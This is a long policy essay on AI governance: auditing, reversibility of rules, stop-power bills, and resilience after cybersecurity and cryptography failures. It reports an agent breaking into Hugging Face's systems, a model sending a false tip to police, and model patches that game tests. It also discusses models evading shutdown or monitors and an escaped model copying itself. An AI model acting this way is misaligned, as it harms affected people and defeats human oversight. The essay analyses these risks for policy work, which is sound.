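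On this schedule, a company hires its auditor a month before the standards are due, and it writes those standards itself. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer meets its own standards even if they are too low. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The board committee may not be a strong check either. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

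The accord is still better than nothing. An outside evaluator who gets real access can find things the company missed, and a director who has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a developer to drop them when they become inconvenient, although developers will presumably still pay for them.

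### Safeguards for the gatekeeper

Four common protections work against different failures.

| Safeguard | Capture | Political misuse | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Outsiders can spot special treatment | Officials have to explain exceptions | The agency has to settle its standards in advance |
| Judicial review | Weak, because few people can challenge an approval | Strong, if courts see the evidence and act quickly | Little help, and lawsuits take up staff time |
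| Funding by a fixed levy | A company can't reduce the agency's income by leaving | Some help, if the president can't withhold the money | Pays for experts |
| Rotation of examiners and auditors | Prevents long, comfortable relationships | Little effect | Can make it worse, because experience is lost |

Publishing the criteria would probably have helped most in June. If the Commerce Department had announced how serious a jailbreak must be before it would restrict a model, Anthropic could have tested the reported technique against that standard within days, and outsiders could have judged whether the government was treating OpenAI the same way. The government can publish its thresholds, procedures and reasons while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do. Published criteria can still be bad, and large companies will try to influence them, but their rivals can at least read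 them.

Judicial review protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer whose model the government blocks has lawyers and an obvious injury. If the agency wrongly approves a dangerous model, people who fear harm from it may be unable to sue until it harms them. In 2024, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because the doctors who brought it had no standing. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. A court would have had to act within 18 days to make a difference to Fable 5, so Congress would need to provide for fast hearings. The judges would also need to be able to see classified evidence.

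The board that inspects American audit firms is a useful model for funding. Public companies pay for it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so no company can lower its fee by finding a friendlier inspector. Congress could charge frontier developers in the same way, perhaps based on their spending on AI research, and use the money for government testers and for auditors assigned by a public body. The testers would then depend less on the companies they test. But the agency's budget could still fall sharply if one of the few large developers failed, so the fund would need a reserve.

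Rotation is common in finance. The lead partner on an American company's audit has to change every five years, and the European Union generally makes large companies change audit firms after ten. A new auditer is less attached to the client but takes time to learn how it works. This is a bigger problem in AI, where few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. If an agency moved its examiners every year and barred them from industry jobs for five years afterwards, it might have trouble hiring any. It would keep more of their knowledge if it rotated only the lead examiner, shortened the ban and raised pay. A new person would still take over the judgments that companies most want to influence.

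## Can a mistaken intervention be undone?

Even an honest and competent gatekeeper will sometimes adopt the wrong rule, and how much damage the rule does depends partly on whether anyone can correct it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why correction is often difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

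A hospital can drop an AI system for scheduling surgery after a week's trial. Five years later, after laying off its schedulers and connecting the system to staffing and billing, the hospital may have to keep the system despite knowing it is flawed. Collingridge advised decision-makers to favor choices they could easily correct once they found a mistake.

Rules also become entrenched, so a government that acts early to keep a technology from becoming entrenched may later struggle to undo its own rule. Companies hire compliance staff, auditors build businesses around a licensing law, and large developers may come to value the law because it keeps out smaller competitors.

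### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, for instance by flooding a valley behind a dam, when nobody knows how much people will value the land later. Planners who wait can still build the dam, but they can't get the valley back once they've flooded it. Building therefore has to be better than waiting by a margin, called the option value of waiting, that reflects what the planners might learn. Claude Henry showed the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

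The same reasoning applies to a rule about AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a risk is real. In each of two periods, a rule gains 10 if the risk is real and loses 8 if it isn't. Everyone learns the truth after the first period, and removing the rule then costs 1. The government has three choices:

- **Adopt a rule that nobody can remove.** On average it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 in each period, or 2 in total.
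- **Wait.** The first period is worth nothing. In the second, the government adopts the rule only if the risk is real, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- **Adopt a removable rule.** It is worth 1 in the first period. In the second, the government keeps it if the risk is real and removes it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The total is 5.5.

On average, the irrevocable rule is worth 2, which is better than nothing, but waiting is worth more than twice as much. The removable rule is worth slightly more than waiting, and remains better as long as the loss from removing it is less than 2.

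Now suppose that the risk, if real, also does permanent harm of size *H* in the first period unless a rule prevents it. Waiting is then worth 5 − 0.5*H*, while the value of the two rules doesn't change. If *H* is greater than 6, waiting is worse than either rule, even the one nobody can remove. If *H* is 20, waiting loses 5 on average. But if a real risk has only a 10 percent chance of doing the harm that early, *H* has to exceed 60 before waiting is the worst choice. So two people who agree about option value can still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how soon an irreversible harm could arrive or how fast society could adapt to it.

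If the government learns nothing during the first period, waiting only postpones a rule worth 1 per period, so waiting is worth 1 and adopting the irrevocable rule immediately is worth 2. Some evidence about AI will reach the government only if a rule requires companies to provide it, which is a reason to adopt reporting duties before anything stricter.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this way of thinking into a strategy for governments. Their essay, published in April, rests on four assumptions:

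1. AI could bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with so much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

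The essay does not defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to accept the rest.

On these assumptions, governments should delay strict rules and prepare to regulate well. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to a federal office, with audits to follow. The government would protect whistleblowers, test models itself and help developers protect their model weights from theft. It would also recruit more experts than it currently needs, perhaps including a reserve corps of staff from private companies it could call on in an emergency.

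Winter and Bullock think these measures would hardly burden companies, so most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. The strategy is "radical" because they want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that, given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worth paying for. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure that might help, so it is of little use in choosing among them. AI specialists are also scarce, and an agency that assigns its few to a measure that is unlikely to help can't use them for something more promising.

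One objection from people who want no new rules is that governments usually regulate new technologies badly. Winter and Bullock largely agree. They think overregulation of nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and they point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes similarly important to national security, the government will step in anyway. It is likely to be harsher and clumsier if it is unprepared.

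The other objection is that a regulator with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected officials to prevent it. They also left broad new emergency powers out of their program because a government could use them against its political enemies. The 18-day export control on Anthropic's models in June offers some support for their side, since the government's lack of capacity and knowledge evidently didn't stop it from taking drastic action.

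Those who want strict rules now argue that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a large chance of ordinary benefits. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that limits on AI in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. They add that rules are hard to change once governments commit to them. The irrevocable rule in the example above has this problem, which is a good reason to avoid adopting a detailed rule too early.

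The reply is weaker on timing. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. But if the first clear sign of danger is the irreversible harm itself, a government that waits for one will act too late. Advocates of strict rules can still support nearly everything in the program, as the essay urges, but they reasonably worry that legislators who have funded a testing office will feel they have dealt with the problem.

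### Undoing a rule and undoing its effects

Repealing a rule doesn't reverse everything that happened because of it. The effects are hardest to reverse when model weights have been published. A developer can take the files down within minutes, but it can't recall or retrain the copies that other people already have. A developer with secure weights can delay a release until its safeguards are ready, as Winter and Bullock point out, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the model.

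A developer that holds back a model's weights can usually reverse that decision by publishing them later. Option value therefore favors a delay, during which outsiders can test a version that runs on the developer's servers. But until the weights are published, researchers can't study the model as thoroughly, and small firms can't use it without depending on a supplier. The delay also preserves the choice only until somebody else publishes a model with the same abilities.

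A country that pauses AI development can partly recover the lead it loses. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of a rival and pauses for eight, which cuts its lead to four months. A pause of more than 12 months would have put the rival ahead. Repealing the pause doesn't restore the lost eight months, because the lead stays at four if both countries then advance at the same speed. To regain them, the country has to advance faster than its rival, which is plausible if it has far more computing power, as Parrack estimates the United States has over China.

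Closing an agency is legally simple but can take years. The Civil Aeronautics Board outlasted airline deregulation by about six years. Rebuilding an agency can take even longer. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has never replaced it. An unnecessary new regulator will probably waste money for some years, while a useful one that Congress abolishes by mistake may be gone for decades.

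Treaties often include a clause on how to withdraw. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the following June. An AI treaty could have a similar clause, which might make governments less afraid to sign. But a country that leaves can rejoin only if the others take it back, and by then they may have started building what the treaty had banned.

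### When opponents do the undoing

The removable rule did best in the example because the government removed it only after learning that the risk wasn't real. Actual governments can remove a rule without learning anything about the risk. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule under the order that would have made developers report regularly on their safety tests and on how they protected model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that roughly five companies would have had to send one email every few months. Companies that commented suggested changes, but none objected to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the proposal after the revocation.

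Some of the Biden administration's work outlasted the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up to test models, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the government missed the regular reports it would have received in the meantime, and some practice in handling sensitive information.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 that would cancel Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and bar federal spending on it, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026). A future president could also revoke the order without waiting for Congress.

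An irrevocable rule is the better choice only when opponents are quite powerful. In the example, a removable rule is better unless opponents have more than about a 64 percent chance of removing it when the risk is real. Supporters may still be tempted to make a rule as hard to remove as possible, because they tend to think the chance that the risk is real is above 50 percent.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. The European Union's AI Act was due to apply its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for many uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were late, which was a practical reason for delay, but the proposal could also have been a concession to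 industry, as critics said. The dates are in the act itself, so the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to change them, which at least forces the Commission to argue for the change in public.

American agency regulations are harder to undo than executive orders but easier to undo than statutes. An agency can repeal its own regulation, but it has to give good reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration because an agency had not adequately explained why it dropped a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Having to give reasons that a court can check won't stop a determined government, but it makes repealing a regulation depend more on evidence than revoking an executive order does.

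### Expiry dates and review clauses

Legislators can also decide in advance what happens if nobody acts. An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a certain date but leaves it in force until someone changes it. The two would work equally well if legislators always acted on what they learned, but Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. The table uses the earlier example without the permanent harm, and assumes the legislature passes the bill it needs only 30 percent of the time.

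| Choice | Value if the legislature always acts | Value if it acts 30 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with a review clause | 5.5 | 3.05 |
| Irrevocable rule | 2 | 2 |
| Rule with an expiry date | 5.5 | 1.65 |
| Waiting | 5 | 1.5 |

Waiting goes from nearly the best option to the worst, because a legislature too slow to repeal a bad rule is also too slow to pass a good one. The review clause does best because losing a needed rule does more harm here than keeping a useless one. The expiry date would do better than the review clause if the chance that the risk is real were below about 39 percent. Legislators might therefore attach review clauses to reporting duties, which do little harm if they prove unnecessary, and expiry dates to heavy restrictions.

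An expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to end a rule. Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers the surveillance of foreigners abroad, needs periodic renewal. In June 2026 a bill to extend it failed in the House, 198 to 218, under a procedure that required two-thirds in favor (wtfvote.us, 2026). Supporters of an AI rule with an expiry date would have to win renewal votes repeatedly.

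Expiry dates can also limit the damage from preemption. June's draft of the Great American AI Act limited preemption to three years, after which states could presumably have enforced their own laws again if Congress did nothing. Winter and Bullock oppose broad preemption without a federal replacement partly because Congress would be unlikely to reverse it. A time limit partly addresses that concern, though a state might have lost its enforcement staff by the time its law took effect again.

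### Triggers for later rules

Another approach is to pass a rule now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. LawAI (2026), the research institute that Winter directs, describes this as a trade in which people who want early regulation accept a delay and people who want to wait commit to regulating later. A fixed starting date could serve the same purpose, but nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so each side would worry that the date was wrong.

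LawAI proposes an "automatability trigger", which delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Its example is a hypothetical ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities. The ban would start one month after the secretary of commerce found that an automated system could identify the models the ban covered. The system would have to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless models and miss at most 1 percent of covered ones. It would also have to be available to every company for at most $10,000 per check, so that small developers could afford to comply.

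This design depends on a single official, the secretary. The sample text doesn't require the secretary to make a decision, and LawAI acknowledges that one who dislikes the rule could delay it for years. Legislators could add a latest starting date, so that inaction could delay the rule only until then. A deeper problem is that the trigger measures the cost of compliance rather than the danger. LawAI argues that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That may not hold where the danger comes from a narrow skill, such as designing a pathogen.

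Definitions need a similar way to change. SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such thresholds, but they acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power.

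A regulator may also be able to correct a rule in only one direction. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the new official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The summary mentions no power to lower them. The official could therefore stop covering models that had become harmless, but might need a new law to cover a dangerous one trained with less than 10^26 operations.

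### Powers to stop a model

A temporary stop power is the most direct way to act before the facts are clear. Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would create one, and they have nearly opposite strengths. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a stop power to the Department of Homeland Security.

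| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the government can act | Before any harm, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Only after a serious incident |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No expiry date |
| First appeal | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision due five days later |
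| Court review | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Available if the company files within 60 days of the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding with reasons. The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but would have to justify each renewal with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

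Court review comes late, however. No judge could pause a provisional order before a final one existed, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issued a final one, the courts might never examine it. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts, and Congress would have to receive a copy of each order within three days. Letting a judge review the order within a week or so, while it stayed in force, might strike a better balance. This would protect the developer from a baseless order without putting a dangerous model back into use during the case.

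The FRONTIER Act would also be the only legal way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out improvised methods like June's export control, but only if officials gave catastrophic risk as a substantial reason. An official who gave another reason might avoid the bill's time limits.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The government could order a shutdown after an AI system interfered with an instruction to turn it off, hid an ability from a monitor, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, among other incidents. Waiting for an incident reduces the risk of a needless shutdown, but some of the harm has already happened by then. An order could last indefinitely. The company could petition against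 it, but the petition would not pause the order and would count as denied if the government didn't answer. A court could review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the bill would probably not cover that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

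The Kill Switch Act handles reversal better than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, so that investigators could study what had happened and the company could restart the model if the order proved to be a mistake. The bill would also direct the department to consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. A hospital that relied on the model could then keep operating with a weaker one.

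Either power works only while the developer controls the model. A FRONTIER Act order would normally also cover fine-tuned and merged versions, and would bind anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer to get around it. But it could do little about copies already abroad.

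## Is there time to recover when a safeguard fails?

A government that can stop a model within days still acts too late if the harm spreads within hours. Resilience works when people can survive a harm, notice it and repair the damage faster than it grows. When they can't, safety depends almost entirely on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defenses to sit outside the model, and people who want strict preventive controls could both accept this. They disagree about which AI risks leave enough time to recover.

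Suppose a program that copies itself has infected 100 computers, and the number doubles every day. If defenders take three days to notice and four more to stop it, the program reaches 100 × 2^7, or 12,800 computers. If the number doubles every 12 hours instead, the program reaches 100 × 2^14, or about 1.6 million, in the same seven days. Noticing two days sooner would cut that to about 100,000.

Some harms spread too fast for people to contain. On January 25, 2003, the number of computers infected with the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. But cleaning up was fairly easy, because the worm existed only in a computer's working memory and restarting the machine removed it. Microsoft had also published a patch that blocked it six months earlier.

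### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security has the best data on how quickly people repair things. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 flaws added to the main public catalog in 2026 by November 9. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the total had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. It also reported that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. Attackers are therefore using about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

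Much less is known about how many of the new flaws have been fixed. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to give security researchers and software companies its strongest models for finding flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's breakdown of Anthropic's public ledger as of November 2. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers but not yet fixed, a repair rate of about 4 percent. In the eight weeks before that update, the project's findings grew by 11,813 and its recorded fixes by 15.

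These figures probably make repair look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it omits those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck has traced 442 catalog entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. Many reports also describe nothing dangerous. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 and rated six as low severity.

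Someone still had to read all 34. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it lacked the people to check more. AI has made it much faster to search for flaws, but not to check them.

It may not have done the same for patching either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked one route and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six flaws is a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may already be narrower.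 But a patch that only seems to work is worse than a slow one, because people stop looking for the flaw.

### How long the buffer lasts

Defenders have an advantage while only a few companies have a dangerous capability and restrict access to it. This period, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", ends when anyone can download a model with that capability, so its length depends on how far open-weight models trail frontier models.

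The research group Epoch AI put that lag at about a year in November 2024, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used an index combining many benchmarks and estimated an average of about three months. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure for 2026 is also a few months at most. If the shorter estimates are right, a model with similar abilities to the one Anthropic gave defenders in April could have become public any time from July 2026 onward. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the rating agency Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. A three-month lag would therefore leave defenders hardly any spare time.

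The lag understates the time available in one respect. It measures how far open-weight models trail the best models the public can use, but leading developers have stronger models they haven't released. If developers use those models to warn defenders, the buffer starts earlier.

Progress at the frontier is also speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work at the company, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was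 responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion from the data.

If the doubling is real, a three-month lag now contains about as much progress as six months used to. That helps defenders with early access, because their tools are further ahead of what attackers can download. It hurts everyone whose repairs take a fixed amount of time. If a hospital needs a year to replace its old systems, attackers would improve as much in that time as they used to in two years. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to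 prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell defenses against such attacks, but the patching figures make the warning plausible.

### The cryptography disclosure

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update really came from its manufacturer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can patch them. Users of the affected methods have to move to different ones, which is a much larger repair than fixing a single program.

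Neither company has named the methods. In a post excerpted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from official advice that a common family, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The companies and the US and British governments all say there is no immediate threat to the public. Three things seem to have limited the damage so far.

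The companies told the US government before they told the public. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed on December 3 that it was new and valid. Eight companies that run much of the internet's infrastructure backed the NSA's advice on the day it appeared (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how quickly they gave the warning.

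When researchers withhold their methods, an attacker who knows that a weakness exists still has to find it. But secrecy can also cause confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week in which rumors grew to include the collapse of online banking. Without the details, a company with limited staff also can't tell which of its systems to replace first. And the secret may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other and a third could do the same.

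**Replacements already existed.** In 2016, NIST began looking for cryptographic methods that could resist future quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. These methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. According to Martin, about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses them, and many phones and browsers will get them through automatic updates. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

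Having replacements mattered most, and that was partly luck, because cryptographers had prepared them for quantum computers, not for AI. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning codebreaking, because the switch to the replacements was already under way. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2016, there would have been a warning but no agreed replacements.

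However, on November 30, Anthropic published a different result, also found with unreleased models, about two of the replacement standards. It describes a way a quantum computer could, in theory, break them faster than any previously known method. The attack is far from practical. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated it would take at least a 302-digit number of operations. Still, within one week AI had exposed weaknesses in both the old encryption and its replacements, though of very different severity. Better codebreaking by AI could therefore cause both to fail. This is a reason to value HQC, the backup NIST has chosen, which rests on different mathematics from either.

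### What migration can't repair

The NSA's advisory, which Tsai quotes, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Changing the encryption protects future messages but not the copies adversaries already have.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca compared three numbers: *x*, how many years information must stay secret, *y*, how many years migration takes, and *z*, how many years remain before an attack works. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will be exposed while they still matter. Suppose a company's plans stay sensitive for five years, migration takes four, and an attack becomes practical in eight. A plan sent at the end of the fourth year stays sensitive until the end of the ninth, a year after the attack becomes practical. Finishing the migration one year sooner would close the gap. If the attack is only six years away, the company has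 to finish within one year to protect its plans. Medical records that must stay private for 30 years are exposed whatever it does.

Old equipment makes *y* large. The NSA's advice includes planning for devices that nobody can update, and it emphasizes buying systems whose cryptography can be replaced later (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. Organizations with the least money and staff, including many that run critical infrastructure, are likely to finish last.

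### Noticing and reporting

Researchers found the cryptographic weaknesses because they were looking for them. Other failures have taken longer to discover. Philadelphia's police learned of Claude's false murder tip 81 days after the model sent it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even a planned warning can arrive late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

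Laws on incident reporting are meant to shorten such delays. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The act requires incidents involving these general-purpose models to be reported "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines in days.

| What happened | High-risk systems | Most capable models, under the code |
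|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but they generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore obey the law and still report months after the event. This gives companies some reason not to monitor closely, unless regulators also check their monitoring.

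The act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so it generally leaves out near misses. Claude's false tip would probably not count as a serious incident, although it showed that an agent could act on a real government website without its developer noticing. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

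Coverage is also patchy. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and it is unclear how far the act applies to models that developers use only internally. A report to a regulator also protects other people only if someone passes the warning on to them and they know how to respond.

### A registry of plans

That last step is Mengesha's main concern. Developers' safety policies specify triggers for action, such as a model passing a test for dangerous biology skills, but these triggers are internal and divided by type of danger. They don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of the company but can't improve itself further. Hospitals and cloud providers wouldn't know how the developer planned to respond, and the developer wouldn't know their plans.

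Mengesha thinks the neglect has an economic cause. A company that pays for backup staff or agrees to slow down bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, because each player expected the others to hold back.

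He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as the theft of a frontier model.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an if-then plan. It gives the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
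3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and contradictions.
4. The participants practice the scenarios, and the panel revises the library after each drill or real incident.

A developer's plan for a stolen model might rely on cloud companies closing the thief's accounts within an hour, even though the largest cloud company would wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and without the registry the two companies would discover the conflict during the theft.

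Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act once its own trigger was met. But the bond might give the company a reason to set the trigger high, so the panel would need some power to reject triggers that were too lax.

Mengesha lists other ways his registry could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they couldn't carry out, or treat filing a plan as enough preparation. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or industry might capture it. Details would have to be confidential because they could help a thief. But a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular drills, which would expose many of the plans that companies couldn't carry out. It would also fail fairly gracefully, because participants would keep their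 plans and contacts if the registry closed.

### When there may be no second attempt

Recovery requires that people can still respond, and those who fear losing control of an advanced AI system doubt that they could. Unlike flawed encryption, a system pursuing its own goals has a reason to hide the failure, copy itself to other computers and interfere with the repair. If it also plans better than the people responding, extra time helps it more than it helps them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first such failure to kill everyone.

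Recovering well from smaller incidents doesn't offset the risk of permanent loss of control. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 2 percent chance of such a loss. Over ten generations, the total chance is about 18 percent. Repairing every lesser incident perfectly wouldn't change that total, while prevention that halves the risk per generation would cut it to just under 10 percent. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. He also thinks that learning from failures becomes less feasible as they get more severe and leave less time to respond.

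Supporters of resilience can reply that the 2 percent isn't fixed. If loss of control usually starts small, with a model that escapes clumsily or is caught lying, people who investigate those cases can make the next generation safer. An escaped model also needs computers to run on, and secure networks would make those harder to seize. Both replies depend on facts that people could investigate now:

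- **Whether small failures come first.** If problems in one generation of models reliably show up in a milder form in the previous one, there is time to learn. If a new model often has a serious problem that no earlier one showed, there may not be.
- **How well hidden behavior can be found.** Researchers can train a model to misbehave secretly and see how often monitors that don't know what to look for detect it. A rate that falls as models improve would favor prevention.
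- **How fast people can respond.** In a drill, one team could play an escaped model with stolen passwords and a limited amount of computing power, while developers and cloud companies tried to find and remove it. If removal takes two weeks and the copies could double every day, recovery isn't a realistic plan.

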